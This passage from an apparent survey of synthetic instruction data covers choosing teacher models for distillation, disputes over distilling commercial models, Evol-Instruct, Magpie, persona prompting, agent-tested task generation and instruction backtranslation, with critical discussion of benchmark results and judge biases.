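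In the main experiment, each teacher model answered the same 100,000 model-written instructions, and the researchers trained five base models, of 1.5 to about 4 billion parameters, on each set of answers. GPT judges then compared the trained models' responses with those of GPT-4 models on two tests, the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2 and the 500 harder queries of Arena-Hard. The headline score averages the two win rates, with the AlpacaEval 2 rate adjusted to reduce the effect of the judges' preference for longer responses.

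In several model families, a mid-sized teacher produced better students than a larger one. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405-billion-parameter version. But Qwen2.5 72B, a large model, was one of the two best teachers. Students also tended to do relatively well with teachers from their own family. Gemma 2 2B learned most from its own tuned version, but this has little practical use because anyone who has the tuned version doesn't need to train another.

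Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with open teachers in a separate experiment, using one student of about 4 billion parameters and a mixture of human-written and model-written instructions:

| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1 | 13.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.9 | 12.4 | 13.2 |
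| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.6 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The gap between the two Gemma teachers on Arena-Hard is equivalent to six or seven of 500 queries, which could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-4 and the best open teachers is much too large for that, but it may reflect the judges' preferences more than GPT-4's teaching. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 came last because it wrote shorter answers than the open models, and judges rate longer answers higher. Students copy their teacher's answer length, and the adjustment for length covers only one of the two tests and may not remove the whole effect. The judges were GPT models too, so any favouritism towards GPT-4's student would have raised its scores and can't explain why GPT-4 came last.

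Xu and colleagues explain their results by compatibility between teacher and student, comparing a large teacher's answers to a college textbook in a primary school. They measure compatibility by the base model's average loss on the teacher's answers before any training, and combine it with a reward model's rating of those answers:

$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}.$$

CAR stands for compatibility-adjusted reward, $r$ is the average rating, $L$ is the average loss, and $\beta$, set to 3 in the paper, controls how much the loss counts. Suppose a strong teacher's answers have a rating of 10 and a loss of 0.5, while a weaker teacher's have a rating of 9 and a loss of 0.3. Their CAR scores are 4.0 and 4.7, so the weaker teacher is the better choice.

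CAR predicted the ranking of teachers well, with an average rank correlation of 0.89 across the five students (1 would be a perfect match). But ratings from the reward model used in CAR reached 0.87 on their own, and did slightly better than CAR for one student. In this study, how well a teacher worked therefore depended mostly on the quality of its answers, as measured by that reward model. Ratings from the other two reward models reached only 0.57 and 0.80, so the choice of reward model mattered far more than the adjustment for compatibility.

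### Later tests of the strongest teacher

The 2024 study relied entirely on GPT judges and didn't look closely at mathematics. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) partly filled both gaps. It trained five students of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and scored them on six benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. The teacher that CAR chose beat the strongest teacher on average for all five students, by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The smallest student's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 15.2% to 24.0%. A judge's bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain such a gain in accuracy. The general instructions and answers came from Xu and colleagues' published collection, so only the mathematics part used new data.

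Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing a teacher for each prompt. All the teachers answered 2,500 prompts, and each answer received a score that combined a quality rating with the answer's probability under the student model. A small model learned from these scores to predict which teacher would suit a given prompt, so each teacher then had to answer only the prompts assigned to it. More than 95% of those prompts went to the smaller teachers, and the resulting students scored 2.7 to 5.6 points higher than students trained on the strongest teacher's answers. Both parts of the score helped, but quality mattered more. This fits the earlier study, in which compatibility with the student made a modest contribution.

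*In Good GRACEs* (2025) had similar results with another selection method, which scores each teacher on the diversity of its data and its fit with the student. Choosing by this score instead of by the teacher's own performance improved students by 7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 2% on MATH. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) applies the idea to individual answers, estimating which of several correct ones would be easiest for the current student to learn from.

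Some results do favor the stronger teacher. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared three teachers on the same prompts and found that the strongest, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, produced the best student. Two of the three were versions of the same model, so they may have differed more in accuracy than in style, in which case their compatibility with the student would have had little effect on the result.

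*Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models from the French company Mistral. During pretraining, these student models learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but they did benefit from a more capable teacher in the later training that turned them into assistants. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, also found that small or undertrained teachers can help larger students in pretraining, and that making a teacher stronger can eventually reverse the gains. The pretraining results are only indirect evidence about instruction data, because pretraining on ordinary text is a different task from copying answers to instructions.

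Together, the experiments indicate that benchmark rank is a poor guide to choosing a teacher for a very small student, especially when the candidates write in different styles. They don't support picking a weak teacher on principle, because bad answers are bad training data even when a student learns them easily. A developer can compare candidates by training the student on a few thousand answers from each before paying for a full dataset.

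### Permission to use the answers

Taori and colleagues limited Alpaca to academic research. LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms barred developing competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures.

In 2026 such terms became the subject of an international dispute. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own. The same post describes distillation as widely used and legitimate. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against those three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

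On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines "adversarial distillation" as the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help build another model. OpenAI published no technical evidence for naming Moonshot (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

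China's commerce ministry had already called the US accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment in July. Researchers quoted that month in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) said there was no evidence for US claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model.

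The law is unsettled. Terms of use are a contract, so they may not bind someone who never accepted them, such as a developer who downloads a dataset someone else published. Copyright may not help the teacher model's owner either, because US law requires a human author. A response that the model wrote alone may not be protected, and if a person contributed enough to count as the author, that is more likely to be the user than anyone at the company.

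## How are model-written instructions made harder and more varied?

A better teacher model improves the answers in an instruction dataset but doesn't change the instructions. Alpaca's instructions were mostly easy, with human raters giving them an average difficulty of about 3 on a scale of 1 to 10. Such data contains few demanding examples for training a student model, so researchers began working on the instructions as well.

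A group led by Microsoft researchers introduced Evol-Instruct in April 2023. The method uses a language model to rewrite existing instructions over several rounds. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe it in *WizardLM*, a paper named after the model they trained on the resulting data.

### Rewriting one instruction

For each instruction, a program picks one of six prompts at random and sends it to ChatGPT. Five of the prompts ask for a harder version of the instruction, and the sixth asks for a new one. The paper illustrates them with rewrites that start from "1+1=?":

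| Operation | What the prompt asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | One more requirement | In what situation does 1+1 not equal 2? |
| Deepen | A deeper and broader question | How to prove 1+1=2 in the Goldbach conjecture? |
| Make concrete | Specific concepts in place of general ones | A word problem about an apple and a banana |
| Add reasoning steps | A problem that takes several steps | What is $x$ if $x^3 + 2x + 3 = 7$? |
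| Complicate the input | Added data, such as a formula, table or code | $1/(\sqrt{2} + 4^2) = ?$ |
| Broaden | A new, rarer instruction in the same domain | What is the speed of light in a vacuum? |

Most of the deepening prompts allow only 10 to 20 extra words and ask for something "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT. Xu, Sun and colleagues wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to harm the trained model. The prompt for complicating the input has no word limit, and its worked examples add whole data files. The broadening prompt asks for an instruction about as long and difficult as the original.

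The results go into the next round. In one branch, the formula in the table becomes Python code that picks a random whole number $x$, and the task is to find $1/(\sqrt{x} + x^2)$. In another, the question about light leads to one about how scientists measure and define its speed, and to a table of its speed in air, water and glass for the model to fill in. Each step has a one-in-six chance of replacing the instruction with a new one, so over four rounds about half of the original instructions are replaced by a different question.

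Even these showcase examples include faulty questions. Nobody could use the Goldbach conjecture to prove that 1+1=2, because it is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. The Python code would crash because it uses a caret for "to the power of", and a caret doesn't mean that in Python. Another rewritten question is how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, but sound can't travel in a vacuum.

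### What the filter removes

ChatGPT also answers each rewritten instruction, and the program then discards the rewrite on any of four grounds:

1. ChatGPT judges that it has the same requirements, depth and breadth as the original.
2. The answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which suggests that ChatGPT couldn't answer.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
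4. The rewrite copies wording from the prompt, such as "rewritten prompt".

When a rewrite fails, the earlier version goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

None of these rules checks whether an answer is right, or whether the question has one. Suppose a rewrite of the equation in the table requires $x$ to be a whole number. The only real solution is about 1.18, so the problem now has no solution. If ChatGPT gives a wrong number instead of a short apology, the example stays in the dataset.

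Xu, Sun and colleagues started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and rewrote them over four rounds. Each round used three ChatGPT calls per instruction, for 624,000 calls in all. They ended up with about 250,000 instructions. If every rewrite had succeeded, they would have had 260,000, including the originals, so the filter seems to have rejected only about one rewrite in twenty.

### How well WizardLM did

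The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on a random 70,000 of these examples to make WizardLM, matching the number of ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna. They also rebuilt Alpaca with 70,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite all its answers. The rebuilt Alpaca is a more useful comparison than Vicuna because it has the same base model, teacher and number of examples as WizardLM, and differs mainly in its instructions.

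| Model | School maths (GSM8K), % | Coding (HumanEval), % | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA), % | Win rate judged by GPT-4 (AlpacaEval), % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt Alpaca 13B | 8.4 | 9.2 | 41.6 | 33.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | 24.3 | 12.5 | 52.7 | 70.4 |
| WizardLM 13B | 37.2 | 24.0 | 50.6 | 75.3 |
| ChatGPT | 80.8 | 48.1 | 47.0 | 89.4 |

Rewriting the instructions clearly helped, particularly in maths and coding, where a program can check the answers. Harder instructions probably also led ChatGPT to write longer answers with more steps, so WizardLM may have trained on more text and more worked reasoning than Alpaca did.

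WizardLM's performance still depended on the starting instructions. When the researchers rewrote ShareGPT prompts instead of Alpaca's, the model's average over nine tests rose from 59.0 to 61.9, but its maths score fell from 37.2 to 31.5. They attribute the fall to the smaller share of maths in the ShareGPT prompts, 4.3% compared with 11.8% in Alpaca's. Using all 250,000 examples instead of 70,000 raised the average by only 1.3 points.

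For the human evaluation, the researchers collected 218 real requests from sites such as GitHub and Reddit, covering 29 skills. Ten annotators ranked answers from four models without knowing which model produced each one, and they preferred WizardLM to Alpaca and Vicuna.

The first version of the paper, *WizardLM* (2023), compared a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, to ChatGPT. Across the whole test set, WizardLM won 28.0% of comparisons and ChatGPT won 40.8%, with the rest tied. On the hardest requests, however, WizardLM won 42.9% and ChatGPT 35.0%. This would mean that a small model had outperformed the model that generated its training data on the requests where ChatGPT's knowledge should matter most.

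There are good reasons to doubt this claim. Even if half of the 218 requests were hard, the margin would be about nine requests. When GPT-4 judged the same models, ChatGPT did better on the hard requests. The preprint attributes the disagreement partly to the annotators preferring neat, vivid formatting and partly to them giving extra credit for code and maths that worked. The published version, which tests the 13-billion-parameter model, no longer makes the claim. In its results, ChatGPT scores about twice as high as this larger WizardLM in maths and coding.

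### Could anyone tell which questions were hard?

The annotators had to assess relevance, knowledge, reasoning, calculation and accuracy across 29 areas, from programming to specialised academic fields. They were well educated, but no one is expert in all of these, and the harder the question, the more a reader has to rely on how convincing the answer looks. In one of the preprint's case studies, the answer to a question rated 9 out of 10 for difficulty expands the abbreviation RLHF incorrectly. A reader who didn't already know the term would probably miss the mistake. The annotators agreed with each other fairly well, with kappa scores above 0.6, but they could still have made the same mistakes.

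The difficulty ratings have a similar weakness. ChatGPT rated each instruction from 1 to 10 without trying to solve it. To check these ratings, the researchers had GPT-4 and five people rate a sample of 600:

| Rater | Alpaca | ShareGPT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 4.63 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.31 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
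| People | 3.15 | 4.55 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

All three rated the instructions as harder after each round, and about two thirds of the increase in the human ratings came in the first round. But they were rating how hard an instruction looks. An instruction with four constraints looks harder than one with a single constraint, even if a model can easily satisfy all four. In a small test of coding instructions reported in *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience gave Evol-Instruct's versions a higher average rating than the originals, but the increase wasn't consistent. The test favoured CodeEvo, the paper's own method.

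Some later projects try to make the rewriting more precise or easier to check. *Tag-Evol* (2025) extracts specific topics from the starting data, such as "exponential correlation", and adds a chosen number of them to each instruction to control its difficulty. In *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025), Evol-Instruct is one stage of a larger pipeline, and a strong model then judges the quality of each rewrite. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) describes 13,000 rewritten instructions with their own checks, either short programs or questions for a judge model. A program can check that a reply has fewer than 100 words, for instance, but not whether its content is true.

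### Smaller models as rewriters

ChatGPT was among the strongest models available when Xu, Sun and colleagues chose it, and later projects generally also used large models for rewriting. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested that choice in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*. They had a small and a large model from each of two families rewrite the same starting instructions, then had one separate model, Qwen2.5 72B, answer all of them. Any difference between the trained students should therefore come from the instructions. Averaging the published scores over the six base models they trained gives:

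| Model that rewrote the instructions | IFEval, % | GSM8K, % | HumanEval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 55.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 37.2 | 58.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 34.8 | 56.7 | 42.7 |

IFEval measures how often a model satisfies requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The small models produced better training instructions in both families, but most of the gaps are only two or three points, and the last amounts to less than one HumanEval problem. These results give no reason to pay for a large rewriter.

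Hui and colleagues suggest that large models follow the rewriting prompt too predictably. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave its most likely next token a higher probability than the 8-billion-parameter model did, so its rewrites had less room to vary. This fits the earlier finding by Zhu and colleagues that base models write more varied text than tuned ones. The evidence is only a correlation, and the small models also made the instructions harder, which alone could explain the gains.

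Harder instructions eventually stopped helping. By the third round, a judge model rated nearly 70% of the small Llama model's rewrites of Alpaca as "very hard", and student models trained on that round's data got worse at following instructions and writing code. The best level of difficulty also depends on the student, since the smallest ones, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, already did slightly better at following instructions when the large model had done the rewriting.

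### Magpie

Evol-Instruct gets variety by altering existing instructions, whereas Magpie, a method introduced in *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), starts with none. It uses the template markers that show a chat model whose turn it is. The researchers gave a tuned model only the marker that opens the user's turn. Since a request usually follows that marker, the model continued the text by writing one. When the model produced its end marker, the program added the marker for the assistant's turn, and the model answered its own request.

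Running this repeatedly produced 3 million pairs of requests and answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version. Writing the 3 million requests took about an hour and a half on four graphics processors, and answering them took 50 hours. At cloud prices, the first dataset would cost roughly $360 and the second $1,100. More than half of the requests in the second dataset were for information, and much of the rest were for creative writing, advice, planning or maths.

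Xu, Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama 3 8B base model on Magpie samples and on other public datasets. The win rates below are against GPT-4 models, as scored by a GPT judge, so they carry the usual risks of such judges:

| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | GSM8K, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, with Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 | not reported |
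| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 652,000 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 48.8 |
| Magpie from the 8B model, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 |
| Magpie from the 70B model, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own training (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

Most of these comparisons mix the effect of the requests with the effect of the teacher. WildChat and ShareGPT, for example, contain answers from OpenAI's models, not Llama 3. The Self-Instruct row avoids this problem because the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced both that dataset and the first Magpie dataset. Even without filtering, the model trained on Magpie's 8B data scored 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2, three times the Self-Instruct score. The Magpie sample was also three times as large, but the other rows contain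 little evidence that size alone could account for the gap.

The two models trained on Magpie data roughly matched Meta's assistant on AlpacaEval 2 but scored about 20 and 24 points below it on school maths. Xu, Jiang and colleagues blame the small share of reasoning problems in the data. They generated 150,000 requests for maths, code and reasoning by putting a description of the desired chatbot before the user marker. Adding these raised the maths score to 63.1%.

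Magpie needs no seed tasks from its users, but it draws on what these Llama models learned from the more than 10 million examples Meta used to tune them. A Llama base model trained on Magpie data is therefore learning from a tuned version of Llama, and a good deal of its improvement comes from Meta's private data and the people who helped create it.

It is less clear how the tuned models learned to write users' requests, because developers usually mask the user's part of each example during training. Magpie works even with models trained this way, and Xu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that such models still implicitly memorise what requests look like. Pretraining may also contribute, since the web contains many questions.

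*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) tested OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by prompting it with template markers and searching the training set for the closest match to each output. Many outputs were identical or very close to training examples. Llama's data isn't public, so nobody outside Meta can run the same check on Magpie. But the finding suggests that a dataset made this way could republish parts of a company's private training data. Xu, Jiang and colleagues say they wanted to create new public data, not extract private data, but the method may do some of both.

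### Personas

Another easy way to get variety is to describe a person in the prompt and ask for a request that this person might make. A nurse and a retired engineer would presumably ask different questions about the same medicine. Early collections of such descriptions came from web text. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas, invented people based on census and other official statistics so that the mix resembles a real population. The Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japanese set to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000. Training on these examples raised a model's accuracy on legal questions from 15.3% to 79.3%, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the personas.

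Persona descriptions may not need to be long. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) found that personas made models' wording more varied, especially for larger models, but that detailed personas did little better than brief ones. The model-written prompts in the study were still much less varied than human-written ones. The study's diversity measures, like ROUGE-L, compare wording rather than meaning.

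### Trying the tasks out first

The Evol-Instruct researchers judged difficulty by reading the instruction. Having models attempt the task is a more direct test, and Meta's Autodata method uses this approach. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design tasks, test them and revise its approach. They call the version they tested Agentic Self-Instruct.

The agent directs four models. A challenger writes a task, a weak solver and a strong solver attempt it, and a judge scores their answers. In the first experiment, the challenger read a computer science paper and wrote a question, some context, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of weighted points that a good answer should contain. The weak solver was Qwen3.5 4B, the model the researchers planned to train, and the strong solver was Qwen3.5 397B. Kimi K2.6 served as the agent, the challenger and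 the judge.

Each solver could try the question three times. The agent accepted it only if the strong solver averaged at least 65%, the weak one scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. If the question failed, the challenger received the reasons and wrote another from a different angle. Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average, and 80% of the rejected questions were too easy. The first question was usually a request for a general summary, and later ones were about particular steps or design choices in the paper.

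For comparison, Kulikov and colleagues used chain-of-thought Self-Instruct, in which a model reasons step by step before writing a task but doesn't test the task. On the resulting questions, the two solvers scored almost the same, 67.7% and 69.6%, even though one was about a hundred times larger. On the agent's questions, they scored 45.8% and 77.2%.

The untested legal questions were instead too hard. The weak solver averaged only 15.9% on them, and many of its attempts scored zero. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning rather than SFT. In this training, the model writes several answers to each question, and those that score above the group's average become more likely. If every answer scores zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. The agent's legal questions were easier, with a weak-solver average of 28.3%,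 and scores varied more between attempts.

The researchers then trained copies of the weak solver on equal numbers of questions from each method:

| Test, scored from 0 to 1 | Before training | Chain-of-thought Self-Instruct | Agentic Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, untested questions | 0.630 | 0.727 | 0.774 |
| Computer science, agent's questions | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| PRBench-Legal, graded by GPT-5 | 0.280 | 0.377 | 0.441 |
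| Principia, maths and physics | 0.504 | 0.511 | 0.515 |

Training on the agent's questions improved the student models in all three fields, although the gain on Principia was tiny. The legal result is the most convincing, because the test came from outside the project and GPT-5 did not help write the training questions. The trained model even beat the untrained 397-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.404, but the comparison favours the smaller model because only it had been trained to meet legal rubrics. In computer science, Kimi wrote the questions and rubrics, supplied the training scores and graded the final test, so the student may have partly learned Kimi's preferences.

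Two sets with the same number of questions can also differ in cost. The agent went through more than 10,000 computer science papers to get 2,800 accepted questions, and a final quality check left 1,300. Kulikov and colleagues didn't test whether they could have done as well for the same money by writing many more ordinary questions and keeping the few that separated the two solvers.

They also had a second program revise the agent's instructions, keeping a change only if it raised the share of questions that passed a similar set of thresholds. After 233 attempts, that share had risen from 62.1% to 79.6%. One new rule was to reject any question that a solver could answer without having read the paper. Another removed penalties from the rubrics, because they had lowered the strong solver's scores without helping to distinguish the two solvers. The pass rate measures how reliably the agent produces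 questions of the intended difficulty, not how much a student learns from them.

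## Can models write the questions for answers that people wrote?

Self-Instruct, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and Magpie all use a model to write the responses. Instruction backtranslation instead takes its responses from web pages that people wrote, and uses a model to write only the instruction that each page might answer. Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in August 2023 in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* and called the resulting model Humpback.

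### The idea from machine translation

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning in two languages. Such pairs are scarcer than text in a single language. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) trained an English-to-German system using 3.6 million German sentences that had no English versions. They had a German-to-English system translate the sentences, then used the machine's English paired with the original German as training data. This raised the English-to-German system's scores by 2.8 to 3.4 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

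The machine's errors were all in the English input, so the system still learned to produce German from ordinary German text. The quality of the English mattered surprisingly little. Replacing a German-to-English system that scored 22.3 on BLEU with one that scored 28.3 improved the final system by less than one point.

In instruction backtranslation, the instruction corresponds to the English sentence and the response to the German one. Li and colleagues computed the training loss only on the response, so a clumsy instruction doesn't teach the student to write clumsily. But an instruction can still do harm if the response doesn't answer it.

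The method assumes that some text on the web would be a good response to some request, and that a model can infer the request.

### One web page, from text to training example

Li and colleagues started with 3,200 seed pairs from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They took only English opening exchanges whose responses human annotators had ranked highest. They then trained the LLaMA base model on these pairs in both directions. The forward model learned to write a response to an instruction, as in ordinary SFT. The backward model learned to write an instruction for a response, with the loss

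$$L(\psi) = -\sum_{(x,y) \in S} \log p_\psi(x \mid y),$$

where $S$ is the set of seeds, $x$ is an instruction, $y$ is its response and $\psi$ stands for the backward model's parameters. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) uses the same loss to describe the method, and proposes a variant that needs no seeds.

The responses came from ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages. A program cut the pages into segments, each containing the text under one heading. It dropped segments that had fewer than 600 or more than 3,000 characters, contained repetitive sentences, or came under headings such as "advertisement". The researchers sampled 502,133 of the remaining segments.

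One segment about diamonds opens by naming the round old European cut as the favourite for engagement rings in the Art Deco era, then has short sections on the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts. The backward model wrote the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era" for this segment.

The instruction is plausible but doesn't quite fit the answer. The section on the Asscher cut describes its shape and when it was invented, but doesn't mention its popularity. The section on the emerald cut dates its standardisation to the 1940s, after the Art Deco period. A student model trained on this pair learns to answer a request for a list with several paragraphs of loosely related history.

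The forward model then writes a brief reason for each pair and rates it from 1 to 5. Under the rating prompt, a response gets 1 if it is incomplete, off-topic or promotional, or if it tells a personal story. A helpful response that reads like a blog or web page gets 3. Every response came from a web page, but only those that seem to come from an AI assistant can get 4 or 5. The diamond segment could score well because it is impersonal and well organised, but if it ended by inviting readers to a showroom, it should get 1.

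The researchers trained a second model on the seeds and the highly rated pairs, and used it to rate all the pairs again without changing the instructions. In this second round, the strictest cutoff, a rating of at least 4.5, kept 41,821 pairs, about one in twelve. They trained Humpback on these and the seeds.

They also added a sentence to each training example to mark its source. The seeds got "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" and the web pairs got "Answer with knowledge from web search". This idea also comes from translation. *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) describes how Caswell and colleagues tagged back-translated pairs and left human translations unmarked. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) reports signs that a separate tag for each kind of machine-made data works even better.

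Humpback performed best when it was trained with the tags and then prompted with both of them together, a combination that never appeared in training. Its win rate was 66.5%, compared with 60.0% for a model trained and used without tags. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What the ratings contributed

Training LLaMA 7B on unrated web pairs didn't raise its win rate against text-davinci-003 at any dataset size, and more data sometimes made the model worse. With highly rated pairs, the win rate kept rising as the researchers added data, and it rose faster than with the other instruction datasets they tried.

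However, the curated web pairs alone did no better than the seeds alone. The large gains came from combining the two. Li and colleagues suggest that the seeds show the model how an assistant responds, while the web pairs broaden the range of tasks and topics.

The rater wasn't very accurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them to be high quality. Of the pairs that the first-round rater selected, 44% were high quality, and it found only 9% of all the high-quality pairs. The second-round rater did better: 52% of its selections were high quality, and it found 44% of all the high-quality pairs. GPT-4 scored 88% and 92% on the same two measures. The ratings seem to have helped by raising the share of high-quality pairs from a fifth to about a half.

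*HSS-Synth* (2026), which applies backtranslation to the humanities and social sciences, checks more directly whether the instruction matches the text. A model answers the invented instruction without seeing the source text, and the paper keeps the pair only if this answer agrees with the source on the main points. This might well catch the diamond example. But it also favours texts whose content the checking model could have produced itself, so it may discard some of the unusual knowledge that makes human writing useful.

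### How well Humpback did

Li and colleagues compared Humpback with other models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4 judging each response against one from text-davinci-003:

| Model | Training examples | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 62.70 |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 71.80 |
| Humpback 65B | 45,000 | 83.71 |
| WizardLM 13B | 190,000 | 86.32 |
| Humpback 70B, from Llama 2 | 45,000 | 87.94 |
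| Vicuna 33B | 140,000 | 88.99 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 5.7 million | 92.66 |

LIMA is a LLaMA model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples from question-and-answer sites and expert writers. Guanaco is the most useful comparison because it has the same base model as Humpback 65B and its data comes from Open Assistant, as Humpback's seed examples do. Humpback had only about a third as many Open Assistant examples, so the web pairs probably account for much of its lead.

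Some of that lead may be due to length. The selected web responses average 1,663 characters, compared with 1,072 for the seeds, and GPT judges tend to score longer answers higher. This version of AlpacaEval didn't adjust for length.

Human raters also preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco, text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude. They compared responses side by side, in random order, on prompts from a pool of 1,130. The researchers chose the 29 raters from about 1,000 applicants, partly because they agreed with the team's own preferences in a screening test. The preference for Humpback over Claude is surprising, because Claude's win rate on AlpacaEval, 88.39%, was higher than Humpback 65B's. But AlpacaEval used different prompts and didn't compare the two models directly.

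Neither kind of judge necessarily checked the facts. One of the paper's examples of improved reasoning is a problem about a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course, taking 20 minutes and then 25. The model trained only on seeds left out the second lap and gave his average speed as 4 miles per hour. Humpback included both laps but gave the speed as 13.33 miles per hour instead of the correct 8.

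Humpback also failed on unusual formats. It couldn't draw a cat in text characters, write a sentence in which every word starts with Y, or produce a sequence of letters that a Braille printer would turn into a picture. Few web pages contain anything like this under a heading, and the filters would probably remove many that do.

### Is Humpback "non-distilled"?

Li and colleagues call a model non-distilled if no external model supervised its training. Humpback fits this definition because people wrote the seeds and the web pages, and models trained from LLaMA generated the instructions and the ratings.

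GPT-4 produced the headline score but wrote none of the training data, so there was no special reason for Humpback to sound like GPT-4, as a model trained on GPT-4's output might. But the researchers also used win rates to compare design choices such as the tags, so GPT-4's preferences may have influenced the method.

The label also affects which models Humpback is compared with. Humpback 65B scored higher than the other non-distilled LLaMA models of its size, but lower than WizardLM 13B and Vicuna 33B, which are smaller and were trained on output from OpenAI's models. Llama 2 Chat also counts as non-distilled, and it beat the Humpback model built on Llama 2. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on 1.4 million human-annotated examples, over 400 times the number of seed examples used for Humpback.

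### LongForm

Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) published a similar method in *LongForm* four months before Humpback. They used a tuned model, text-davinci-003, to write the instructions, giving it 10,000 web texts and 5,000 Wikipedia extracts and asking what instruction each one might answer. To get variety, they chose web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, sorted them into 10,000 groups by content and took one from each. They also asked for instructions in the style of formal requests, informal chat and search queries.

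Crowd workers judged 97 of 100 sampled instructions relevant to their texts, but a text can be an unsuitable response even to a relevant instruction. In the paper's example of the method, text-davinci-003 wrote "Describe your favorite snack food" for a text in which someone confesses a love for pizza rolls. The instruction fits the text, but an assistant trained on the pair learns to claim that it eats snacks. Humpback's rater should have given such a personal response the lowest score.

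Köksal and colleagues added about 12,700 other examples, including Stack Exchange answers and existing language tasks, and trained LLaMA 7B on the mixture. On recipes, long answers and stories, the model scored 19.7 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with reference texts, compared with 14.6 for Alpaca. People wrote the references, which favours a model trained on human writing. A version trained without the 15,000 backtranslated examples still scored 18.6, so the new instructions weren't essential to this result. The trained models sometimes gave long answers to simple questions because many of the source texts were detailed.

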